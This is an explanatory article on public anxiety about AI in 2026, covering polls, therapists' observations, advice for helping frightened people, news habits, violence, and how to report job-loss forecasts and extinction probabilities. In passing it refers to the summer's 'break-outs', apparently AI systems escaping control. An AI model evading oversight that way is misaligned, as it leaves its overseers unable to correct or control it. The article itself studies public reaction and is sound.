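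The political divide also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters, but the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain". A reporter could therefore write either that fear of AI crosses party lines or that AI is dividing the country.

Britain may be a useful comparison because it has a different government and different party loyalties. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry there after that week's warnings. American politics is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but Britons had also heard about the summer's break-outs, which may have added to their worry.

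Researchers could separate the effect of the warnings from slower trends by comparing people who answered a survey just before September 8 with people who answered the same survey just after. A panel, which interviews the same people more than once, would be better still. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 US adults about AI between June 16 and July 19, and 1,241 of them had also taken part in February and March. Another round of interviews could show who has changed their minds since the early summer. Researchers would also need interviews from August to separate the effect of the September warnings from that of the break-outs.

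### What therapists noticed

Therapists have described distress that opinion polls don't measure. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) collects several of their accounts. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told *The New York Times* that talking about fears of AI had become a regular part of her workday. She said she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career, and that clients outside the technology industry were worried too. The therapist Mark Wilkes, writing in *Deseret News*, called the feeling "techistential dread".

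These accounts are good evidence that some people are distressed enough to raise AI with a professional, but not of how many. Thompson works where unusually many people build AI, own stock in it or fear losing a job to it. Reporters writing about AI anxiety also look for therapists who have seen it, so a therapist whose clients never mention AI is unlikely to be quoted.

Even an accurate count of clients who mention AI would be hard to interpret. Five of a therapist's 25 clients might begin to talk about extinction in September. If all five were already in therapy for anxiety, the news may only have given them a new subject to worry about. If they first came because they couldn't sleep after reading Coxon's posts, the warnings probably caused some harm. In either case, the therapist could truthfully tell a reporter that they were hearing much more about AI.

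Coleman expects the number of such clients to "rise exponentially", but measuring that growth requires at least a starting count. A clinic could provide one by recording each new client's reason for coming and GAD-7 anxiety score, before and after a wave of news. Helplines could count calls about AI as a share of all calls. Web search data are easier to obtain but are a weaker measure of distress, because curious and terrified people may type the same words.

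### Believing in extinction and doing little about it

If 17% of Americans really think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, that is about 45 million adults. Most of them have presumably gone on working, saving and planning holidays. Some probably don't mean what they tell pollsters. In 2023, some people called an alien invasion a likely cause of extinction, and not all of them acted as if they believed it.

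Another explanation is that the Politico question gave no date, so a person could be almost certain that AI will destroy humanity in 300 years and have no reason to change this year's plans. Others may have heard Hubinger and the Pentagon contradict each other and decided to wait.

Many people may care about the danger but care more about other things, and ratings of concern can't show this. Before September, The Argument, an American magazine, held a discussion of what would make AI more important to voters. Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that the answer was "a crisis". Another speaker pointed out that polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. By that standard, the September warnings were still only talk about a future event. Polls that ask people to rank issues, repeated in the same form before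 and after the warnings, could show whether AI became more important to them.

Support for policies is not much better as a guide to whether people will act. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted to slow down. So some people who choose a pause when the alternative is to continue may want something milder. Choosing an option in a poll also takes little effort compared with going to a protest or writing to a senator.

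This is probably in large part because people have no clear action to take, such as buying a smoke alarm. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development, but 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Someone with both views may reasonably think that the government should make companies meet those standards and that their own part is to vote.

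Climate change offers a parallel. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of an earlier AI poll, noted that over half of young people in one survey thought climate change had doomed humanity, yet support for Green parties in Europe had not risen hugely. Those young people could have voted Green, so having a way to act isn't enough to make people act. They may have doubted that their votes would help.

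Similarly, the pessimistic statement that Battiston and colleagues tested increased people's demand for political intervention but not their willingness to sign a petition, even though signing would have taken almost no effort. They may have lacked response efficacy, the belief that an action would work.

People with an obvious way to act have sometimes taken it. Coxon could resign, and Sanders could write a bill. In July, more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter urging the US government to create measures to deliberately slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI. All of these people may also have been more convinced of the danger than the public, so their example doesn't prove that others would act given the same opportunities. To find out, researchers could offer equally worried people different actions, some more likely to work than others, and count how many followed through.

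## How to help someone who is frightened by AI

People who say they are frightened by AI may need help with money, a career decision, insomnia or a mental illness. A friend, parent, teacher or manager can find out which by asking what the person fears, checking how much the fear disrupts the person's life, and separating what the person can influence from what they can't. It makes sense to choose a response only after doing this. Few studies have tested treatments for AI anxiety, as Jo notes, so most of the advice here rests on research into other fears.

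### Ask which threat the person fears

Jo divides AI anxiety into five kinds. People may fear that they can't keep up with the technology, that they will lose their job or role, that systems they can't question will watch and judge them, that the line between humans and machines is blurring, or that AI will end in catastrophe. One fear can strengthen another, so a person who says AI will "end everything" may be worried mainly about their career as an illustrator.

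Jo suggests open questions such as "What are your greatest concerns regarding an AI-driven future?" It also helps to ask what the person expects to happen, by when, and what set off the fear. Someone frightened by layoffs at work needs a different conversation from someone who has spent three months watching videos about extinction.

A helper doesn't have to settle how likely the danger is. Telling a teenager that extinction is a silly idea will probably backfire, because the teenager can quickly find experts who take it seriously. Agreeing that everyone is doomed is no better. When Maria Ojala and Hans Bengtsson surveyed Swedish teenagers about climate change, those who described their parents and friends as supportive and interested in solutions also coped more constructively. The survey can't show that supportive conversations caused the better coping, but such conversations are easy to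 try.

### Check sleep, work and relationships

Jo advises clinicians to judge how much help someone needs by the consequences of their fear, such as lost sleep, worse performance at work or school, withdrawal from other people and thoughts of suicide. Repeatedly searching for AI news and avoiding anything to do with AI are also warning signs. How strongly the person believes in the danger is a poor guide to how much help they need.

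Jo is especially concerned about people who turn to chatbots for comfort. Someone who asks a chatbot every night whether AI will kill them may feel better for ten minutes, then need to ask again. If the chatbot also replaces talks with friends or a therapist, the person may become more isolated.

The following thresholds are a rule of thumb, not a tested screening tool.

| What the helper notices | Reasonable response |
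|---|---|
| Worry that comes and goes, with sleep, work and friendships intact | A conversation, practical help and another talk in a few weeks |
| Two weeks or more of poor sleep, missed work or school, withdrawal, or hours spent looking for reassurance | An appointment with a doctor or therapist |
| Talk of suicide or of hurting someone, hearing voices, a fixed belief that AI is personally tracking or controlling them, or several days with almost no sleep | Urgent help the same day |

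If someone may be suicidal, the helper should ask directly about suicide, since asking does not put the idea into their head. In the United States, anyone can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. If someone is in immediate danger, the helper should call emergency services and stay with the person.

Jo also tells clinicians to distinguish realistic concern from fear out of proportion to the threat. When someone fears losing their job, the clinician can ask what the employer has announced. Fear of extinction is much harder to judge because experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten or more. A better test is whether the person can still consider that they might be wrong. Putting the chance of extinction at 30% is not delusional if the person can discuss their reasons, but someone who is certain that a chatbot has been sending them signals through the street lights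 needs a psychiatric assessment.

### Separate what the person can influence

The person can do this step on a sheet of paper with two columns, one for what they can influence and one for what they can't. A worried worker can usually influence their savings, skills, applications elsewhere and what they ask their manager, but not how fast AI improves or how well their employer's products sell. For someone who fears extinction, the first column may contain little more than their daily life, their vote and perhaps some work with a campaign.

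An item belongs in the first column only if the person can say what it would change. People often put "keep up with the news" there because it feels like doing something, but reading another article about superintelligence doesn't make it safer.

Problem-focused coping suits the items in the first column, while emotion-focused and meaning-focused coping suit those in the second. The evidence for matching them this way is mixed, and most frightened people need some of each kind of coping.

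### What a therapist can offer

Jo recommends three established kinds of therapy, all of which researchers have tested mainly on other problems.

| Therapy | What the person practises | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) | Checking frightening predictions against evidence, and gradually returning to things they avoid | Many trials with anxiety disorders |
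| Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) | Noticing a frightening thought without obeying it, and acting on what they value | Fewer trials, some with anxiety disorders |
| Meaning-centred psychotherapy | Finding purpose beyond a job or achievements | Trials with cancer patients |

Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) has the strongest evidence. In 2018, Joseph Carpenter and colleagues pooled 41 trials and found that CBT reduced symptoms of anxiety and related disorders moderately more than a placebo treatment did, by about 0.56 standard deviations. In a 2012 trial by Joanna Arch and colleagues, 128 people with anxiety disorders improved about as much with acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) as with CBT.

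Meaning-centred psychotherapy may suit someone who has lost their sense of purpose better than someone who lies awake fearing extinction. William Breitbart developed it for people facing death. In his 2015 trial with 253 patients who had advanced cancer, it reduced depression and hopelessness more than a support group did, but there was no detectable difference in anxiety between the two groups.

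CBT therapists often help patients correct exaggerated estimates of danger. This is harder with AI extinction than with most fears, because nobody can look up its probability the way they can look up how often lifts fall. A therapist who insists that the chance is negligible is giving an opinion on a disputed technical question. The patient will also have beliefs that are easier to test, such as "If I stop checking the news, I'll miss something that could save my family."

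ACT avoids the difficulty because the therapist doesn't have to establish whether a thought is true. In Jo's example, the patient puts "I am currently having the thought" before "I will fail because of AI." The rewording is meant to give the patient enough distance from the thought to get on with the day.

Even for job fears, a therapist should be careful with comforting thoughts. Jo suggests replacing "AI will completely replace my job" with the thought that AI may automate some tasks but the patient's judgement and relationships remain crucial. That is true in many occupations, but a translator whose agency has just halved her rates may know that it isn't true in hers, and would get more from help with planning a move to other work.

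### What helps with fear of losing a job

Employers often respond to fear of AI with training. The best evidence on this comes from *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, the study of employees in 27 European countries. Employees who agreed more strongly that their employer gave them the tools or training to work with digital technologies, including AI, had higher wellbeing. The study measured wellbeing by life satisfaction and whether employees could pay their bills. Employees who rated their tools or training one standard deviation higher had wellbeing about 0.21 standard deviations higher on average, a stronger link than for any other workplace factor in the study.

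The link between training and wellbeing was just over half as strong among working-class employees as among middle-class ones, though one statistical check did not confirm this difference. The researchers suggest that people with more education, money and contacts can make better use of the same course. Training may not have caused any of the extra wellbeing, since firms that pay for courses may be better places to work anyway.

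In one study, employees' training was barely related to how threatening they found AI. Training, digital skills and the presence of AI at work together explained only 0.2% of the differences between employees. Those whose workplaces used more AI found it slightly less threatening, by about 0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of exposure, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for similarities between people in the same country. Exposure was also measured by whether software helped to hire, schedule, monitor or assess workers, not by whether they used AI themselves. The study is therefore not good evidence that familiarity with AI calms people.

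Among people who do use AI, however, heavier use seems to go with more fear of job loss. The average US worker in the survey by Hartley and colleagues saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, and each additional ten hours of AI use a week went with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. The more fearful users were also more likely to use AI for programming and mathematics, and the less fearful for writing. A programmer who watches AI do the central part of the job is likely to see more reason to worry than an administrator who uses it to tidy up emails.

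Hands-on practice is sensible for someone who fears they can't learn to use AI. Jo suggests starting with easy tasks, such as summarising a document, so that the person can compare what they dreaded with what happened. But the helper shouldn't promise that practice will also make the person's job feel more secure.

There is better evidence that support from managers reduces the fear itself. The extra fear that Makridis found among frequent AI users was 6.8 percentage points smaller among workers who felt most respected at work. It was 11.1 points smaller among those who felt most strongly that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, although a version of the working paper, *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026), gives a figure of up to 9.0 points. The pattern held when he followed the same workers over time. Good management made little difference to the fear among people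 who rarely used AI.

Managers may have reassured these workers, or the workers may have felt cared for because their employer had no plans to replace them. In the second case, kindness alone won't produce the same result. In *AI is fueling job fears. Strong managers can ease them* (Dunham, 2026), Makridis says that when leaders only tell staff to use AI to be more productive, people can lose sight of the value of their contribution. A manager can do better by explaining which tasks will change, which skills will still matter and how the company will judge performance. If layoffs are possible, the manager should say so, because staff who discover a false promise will not believe later ones.

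Many managers will need help with this conversation. In a Gallup survey of 102 heads of human resources, half had little or no confidence in their managers' ability to guide employees on using AI.

### A worked case of job fear

Maya is an imaginary 26-year-old programmer who tells a friend that AI is ruining her life. When the friend asks what she expects to happen, Maya says her team will shrink within a year and she will be the first to lose her job. She isn't particularly afraid of extinction. She has slept badly for a month but still goes to work and sees people, and she says she has had no thoughts of suicide. A month of bad sleep is reason enough to see a doctor.

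An honest friend would tell Maya that most programmers have kept their jobs so far and that nobody can promise she will keep hers. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to it, but they also cite studies that found job losses among young and entry-level workers like her.

Maya spends $2,800 a month on essentials and has $4,200 saved, enough for six weeks. If she saves $350 a month, she will have $8,400 after a year, enough for three months. The savings would help whether she lost her job because of AI, poor sales or a bad manager, so she doesn't have to work out how likely each is. She also asks her manager which work the team will still need people for, and sets aside Tuesday evenings for job applications.

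The friend's most useful suggestion may be that she stop planning once she has done Tuesday's applications. More planning at midnight on Wednesday will probably keep her awake without making her any safer. If she is still sleeping badly after a few weeks, CBT for insomnia or anxiety would be a reasonable next step, even if her job is in real danger.

### What helps with fear of extinction

Almost nobody has studied how people cope with fear of extinction from AI, so the closest useful research is about climate change. In 2012, Ojala published a survey of how 293 Swedish 12-year-olds coped with climate change. Some looked for things they could do, some played the problem down, and some found grounds for hope, such as trusting scientists or environmental groups to make progress.

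Children who played down the problem did less for the environment. Those who focused on solving it did more, but they also worried more and had more negative feelings in general. Children who used meaning-focused coping also did more for the environment, and they had greater wellbeing. Among the children most focused on solutions, those who also used meaning-focused coping had fewer negative feelings. But this may just be because cheerful children found it easier to be hopeful.

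A 12-year-old worried about the climate can help in a tiny way by cycling to school or turning off the lights, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI. The hope in Ojala's study also depended partly on trust in other people, and most Americans have little trust in the leaders of AI companies. A parent would do better to mention people the child has more reason to trust, such as independent researchers who test AI systems. Any reason for hope also has to be true, because a false one will stop reassuring the child once they look it up.

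People who work on AI safety or follow it closely have written guides for one another. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) advises readers to live a mostly normal life. He tells them to keep saving for retirement, to have children if they want them, and not to run up debts in the expectation that the world will end before they have to repay them. Soares, however, has stopped saving for retirement. In *Here's the Exit* (2022), a writer called Valentine argues that some people use thoughts of doom to sustain a state of alarm that has other causes, and urges them to calm down before deciding anything.

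Neither guide reports a test of its advice. But there is a good practical argument for Mowshowitz's advice, because reaching 70 with no savings is much worse than giving up some holidays to save for a retirement that never comes. Frightened readers may also find the guides more persuasive than a doctor, because the people who wrote them take the danger seriously.

Activism is the most obvious form of problem-focused coping with this fear. In a 2022 survey of 284 US students by Sarah Schwartz and colleagues, anxiety about climate change was less closely linked to depression among those who took part in collective action. Individual action, such as recycling, was not associated with a weaker link. Company and a shared purpose may help campaigners even if the campaign fails, but students who were already coping well may also have been more likely to join.

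Activists can also exhaust themselves. The American activists whom Paul Gorski and colleagues interviewed repeatedly described infighting and movements that treated rest as selfish. Campaigning against extinction adds to this risk, because someone who thinks failure means everyone will die can always justify another hour of work. Activism is more likely to help someone who has a limited task, likes the other activists and can take a week off without guilt. It is a poor choice for someone who already sleeps badly and would spend every evening reading about catastrophe.

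### A worked case of extinction fear

Leo, an imaginary 17-year-old, has stopped studying for his exams. He tells his mother there is no point, because AI will kill everyone within ten years. For three weeks he has stayed up until two in the morning reading posts about it, and he has given up football. His mother asks him directly whether he has thought about suicide, and he says he has not. She makes an appointment with his doctor because he is losing sleep and withdrawing, not because of what he believes about AI.

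She asks Leo where he got the probability, without disputing it, and he mentions Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. If the true figure were 15%, there would still be an 85% chance that AI had not killed everyone by the time he is 27, and he would want his qualifications. Even at 50%, he would be as likely to need them as not. Giving up on the exams makes sense only if he is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone by then, and Hubinger is not that certain.

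This argument may get Leo back to his desk, but it may not calm him, since a 15% chance of everyone dying is still terrifying. So his mother also suggests that he leave his phone in the kitchen at night and go back to football (emotion-focused). She asks him what he would want to do with the next ten years if he couldn't know what came after (meaning-focused). He decides to organise a debate about AI at school (problem-focused), and they agree to talk again in three weeks. If the debate becomes another reason to read until two in the morning, he should hand the organising to somebody else.

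### How much news to read

Jo recommends that anxious patients choose a few reliable sources, limit the time they spend on them, and avoid searching before bed or when their anxiety is high, because people search to feel calmer but find more alarming stories.

The study most often cited to support limits on news consumption is about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Alison Holman, Dana Rose Garfin and Roxane Cohen Silver surveyed 4,675 US adults two to four weeks after the attack. People who had followed six or more hours of coverage a day in the week after the bombing reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near it. The researchers already had information about participants' earlier mental health and adjusted for it, which makes it less likely that the result is entirely due to anxious people following more news.

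However, six hours a day is an extreme amount, and the coverage in the Boston study repeatedly showed injured people, whereas stories about AI and extinction consist mostly of arguments and forecasts. The study is a good reason not to spend all day on frightening news of any kind, but it provides little evidence about how reading a single article affects someone.

*Doomscrolling political news during your downtime predicts reduced engagement at work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 308 full-time US workers, conducted every weekend for nine weeks in early 2024. They were more anxious in weeks when they took in more negative political news than they usually did. But people who habitually took in a lot of it were no more anxious than the other workers.

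The weekly result doesn't show that the news caused the anxiety. If the news did cause it, a sudden increase in news may matter more than a steady habit, and cutting back during a week like the one after Coxon's resignation may help more than giving up news for good. The study also wasn't about AI, and it measured anxiety with a single question.

Switching off seems to help, but only a little. In a randomized experiment before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they knew less about the news. That is a reasonable trade-off for someone who can't act on what they read, but could be a bad one for a worker who needs to know that their employer has announced a restructuring. A simple way to decide whether to read an article is to ask whether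 it could change anything the person will do this month.

### Violence and self-harm

In April 2026, police in San Francisco arrested a 20-year-old Texan whom prosecutors accuse of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was injured. According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), court documents show he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

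The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home pleaded not guilty to charges including attempted murder. His lawyer told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. She told a bail hearing that he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. The judge accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in custody, citing the lengthy planning (Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain detained*). In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reported the defence's claim that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. At that point no court had ruled on his guilt or on how far fear of AI had motivated him.

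The writings are good evidence that AI was on his mind, but they can't show that he would have been harmless if he had never heard of the danger, because people with psychosis often build their beliefs around whatever is in the news. One case also can't show how dangerous the belief is. If about 45 million American adults think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, and one in a million of them attacked someone because of it, there would be 45 attacks, even though almost all believers had attacked nobody.

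Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported some experts' concern that the technology's supporters can create a sense of desperation by describing AI as inevitable and disruptive. This is plausible, though hard to test. It gives helpers another reason not to tell a frightened person that nothing can be done.

It is unclear whether fear of AI has contributed to any suicide. News stories that connect AI with a suicide may not be about fear of AI. For example, MPR News' *What her death reveals about AI risks* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who had used a chatbot, not someone who was afraid of AI. Counting such deaths as evidence about frightening news would confuse two different dangers.

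A friend or parent need not treat someone as dangerous just because they believe AI may kill everyone. But if the person talks about violence as the only option left, has a list of targets or tries to get a weapon, that is reason to call the police or a crisis service at once, whatever they believe about AI.

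## How to report a job forecast or a probability of extinction

Claims that AI will displace 11 million workers or has a 10% chance of killing everyone are easy to report badly, because a headline has room for the number but not the assumptions behind it. A reporter can find most of those assumptions by asking five questions.

1. What exactly does the number measure? A job that AI could partly do is not a job that AI has eliminated, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is not extinction.
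2. Who made the estimate, and what might they gain from it? An interest is a reason to check the method, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong.
3. What period does it cover, and what does it assume will happen in the meantime?
4. What do other informed people think, and why do they differ?
5. What would change the estimate? If the forecaster can't name anything, readers should know that.

### Five different numbers about jobs

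Imagine a law firm with 100 paralegals. AI could do at least one task in 80 of their jobs, but the firm uses it only to sort documents. Over a year, the firm lays off two paralegals, doesn't replace five who resign, and hires four to check the AI's work.

| Measure | Result at this firm |
|---|---|
| Exposure (AI could do some of the work) | 80% of jobs |
| Task automation (AI now does some of the work) | Document sorting, a tenth of working time |
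| Layoffs | 2 people |
| Unfilled vacancies | 5 jobs |
| Net employment | 3 fewer jobs (100 − 2 − 5 + 4 = 97) |

"AI threatens 80% of paralegals" and "Paralegal jobs fall 3%" could both be headlines about the same firm. Even the 3% fall might have nothing to do with AI if the firm had also lost a big client.

Many of the most alarming figures in the news measure exposure to AI. *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026) cites an International Labour Organization study that found one in four workers worldwide had an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. The study also concluded that AI was more likely to transform jobs than to replace them.

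To measure exposure to AI, researchers split an occupation into tasks and ask whether AI could do each one as well as an expert. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reviews 28 of the studies that news articles and opinion pieces cite most often. It objects that an AI model or a non-expert often answers that question, rather than someone who does the job. Exposure scores also treat a job as a list of separate tasks and don't show whether an employer would save money by replacing workers.

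Of the 28 studies, 13 found that AI is causing or will cause significant job losses, 13 found the effect unclear, and two predicted that new jobs would make up for any losses. More than half of the 13 studies that found significant job losses used an AI model to judge what AI could do.

This tally shows that the studies disagree, but the number of studies on each side doesn't show which side is right. TechEquity chose the studies because they were well known, and its pessimistic group mixes measurements of the past with predictions. TechEquity is also an advocacy group, so the question about interests applies to it too. It cites earnings calls and financial filings to argue that many layoffs blamed on AI "had nothing to do with machines replacing workers". Those documents can show that a company had other motives, but they can hardly show that AI played no part.

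Figures on task automation describe what AI already does. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* found that 20% of respondents used AI for at least one task they had previously given to a coworker or contractor. Some contractors lost income as a result, while some busy colleagues just had one less thing to do.

### What a survey of workers can show

In the sociologist Jeff Dixon's poll, about 3% of workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% said they had won a promotion they connected with it. Dixon explains in *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* that YouGov surveyed 1,250 employed Americans between July 30 and August 4, 2026.

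The sampling error, meaning the likely error from questioning 1,250 people rather than everyone, is

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,250) = 0.00946

or about 0.9 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 2.1% and 3.9%. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), a blog post, multiplies the result by the 163.2 million Americans in work. That turns a reassuring 3% into about 4.9 million people, with a range of roughly 3.4 to 6.4 million. Both versions are accurate, and a careful story would give both.

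The formula assumes a random sample, but YouGov's respondents had volunteered for its panel. It also ignores errors that would remain if Dixon had questioned a million people:

- The survey left out everyone who was out of work.
- It couldn't count people whom employers never hired.
- Workers often don't know why they lost a job. About as many were unsure whether AI had cost them one as said that it had.
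- Some people tick the wrong box. If one respondent in 100 ticked "yes" by mistake, a third of the 3% would be false.

The first two errors make the damage look too small and the last makes it look too large, so the 3% could be too low or too high. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised it was so low. The figure is far below the average risk of 20% over two years that workers reported to Hartley and colleagues.

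Other surveys seem to contradict Dixon's because they report percentages of a different group. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* found in 2025 that 13% of people who had lost a job in the past year thought AI had played a role. If one worker in ten had lost a job that year, this would be 1.3% of all workers. The 13% figure comes from only 139 people and has a margin of error of 10 points.

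The wording of the question matters even more. Gallup found that 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason, while SmarterArticles describes a commercial survey in which 53% believed it had contributed. Only 22% in that survey said their employer had confirmed it.

### Jobs that employers never filled

AI could reduce employment without layoffs if companies stopped replacing people who left. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the two organisations' explanation that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

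The 1.5 million figure is estimated by subtracting actual white-collar employment, about 31.9 million, from the 33.4 million there would have been if the 2005–19 trend had continued. The estimate depends heavily on that trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 for some other reason, the estimate would shrink by more than a million jobs.

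Some of the decline is an actual drop in jobs rather than a shortfall from a trend line. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. These figures don't show the cause either, and the researchers warned that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

Irwin and Brown wrote that AI "may be to blame". The same day, NPR covered the report in an interview that Martin (2026) headlined *AI is making it hard for young people to find work, report says*. The Burning Glass Institute also dropped the caution when it subtitled its own report "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers". A reporter has to check whether the method supports the title, even if the researchers chose it.

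Payroll records also suggest an effect on young people, which makes the case stronger than the 1.5 million figure alone does. According to SmarterArticles, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the least exposed. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. They describe the pattern as early evidence rather than proof that AI caused it.

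"Young people are finding it harder to get office jobs, and AI is one likely reason" would be a fair summary of all this.

### Forecasts of future job losses

Some numbers in the news come from scenarios rather than forecasts. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026), for example, drew on Anthropic's outline of three levels of disruption. A scenario describes what would follow if certain things happened. It becomes a forecast only when someone says how likely those things are, so a story that gives one scenario should mention the others.

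The best check on a real forecast is how earlier ones turned out. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents to a 2025 business survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, 14% reported a reduction, yet 39% expected one in the following year. They may be right this time, since AI has improved, but a story about the new forecast should also give the previous one and its result.

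### What "over 10%" means

When Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, he was describing how confident he was, not reporting a measurement. If a weather forecaster often gives a 10% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rains on about one in ten of those days. There is no such record for human extinction.

Waiting won't settle a disagreement about the probability of extinction. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 1% and Hubinger puts it at 10%. The sceptic then gives survival a 99% chance and Hubinger gives it 90%, so survival would favour the sceptic's estimate by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99 / 0.90), which is almost no evidence. Anyone who wants to judge between them has to examine their reasons or compare their predictions about events that happen sooner and more often.

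Personal estimates are also hard to compare because they often cover different periods or assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's figure beside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no period in the interview cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

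Leaving out the condition attached to an estimate can change it a great deal. Suppose someone who agrees with Williams sees a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, which they think would cut the risk from 70% to 10%. Their overall estimate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. A headline that gave 70% without the condition would nearly double it.

Averaging the estimates of famous people doesn't help, because the result depends on who is on the list. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 11 estimates, from under 0.01% for the AI scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The average is about 41% using the midpoint of each range, but it falls to 22% without the three most pessimistic people. Such lists also leave out people who aren't willing to give a number.

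The Forecasting Research Institute handles conditions better by putting them in the question. In May and June 2026, it asked a panel of experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. AI would still be only a capable assistant if progress is slow, but would match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks if it is rapid.

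| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Unlike a single number, the table shows what would change the experts' minds. But someone could easily turn the last figure into the headline "Experts see 10% chance of AI extinction". That would leave out the assumption of rapid progress and the date, and it would misreport the death of a tenth of humanity as extinction.

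### Surveys of experts, and experts who object to them

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes and defends the best-known survey of AI researchers. In 2023, 2,778 researchers each answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kestin and Soares note that the median answer for future AI advances in general was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

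The median was higher, at 10%, when the question was about humans being unable to control AI. This is strange because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, and it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different researchers answered each question, and many were probably giving rough impressions. A reporter can safely write that half of the researchers put the risk at about 5% or more, but shouldn't treat the difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful.

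Reporting "a 5% chance of extinction" would also be wrong. AI Impacts acknowledges that many respondents may have had disempowerment in mind, and that shortening the question to "extinction" can mislead. It adds that the forecasts are probably not very reliable.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics refused for the same reason, the result would be too high. AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that researchers who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the result, but it also means many of the "expert" estimates came from people who had barely thought about the question.

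*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, in which researchers were asked about their worries instead of probabilities. It had 4,260 usable responses from the summer of 2024. When asked for the one thing about AI that worried them most, only 3% of researchers named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control.

The survey question behind RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* can't support its answer, "Our survey suggests not". A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction could easily be more worried about criminals using AI this year, and would then not be counted in the 3%. The two surveys are compatible, but researchers answered both before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed.

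Estimates also depend on who counts as an expert. In 2022, a forecasting tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a good record on questions that resolve within about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives a median chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6% for the specialists and 1% for the superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. The superforecasters may be better at forecasting in general, but nobody knows whether skill at forecasting two years ahead carries over to forecasting 80 years ahead.

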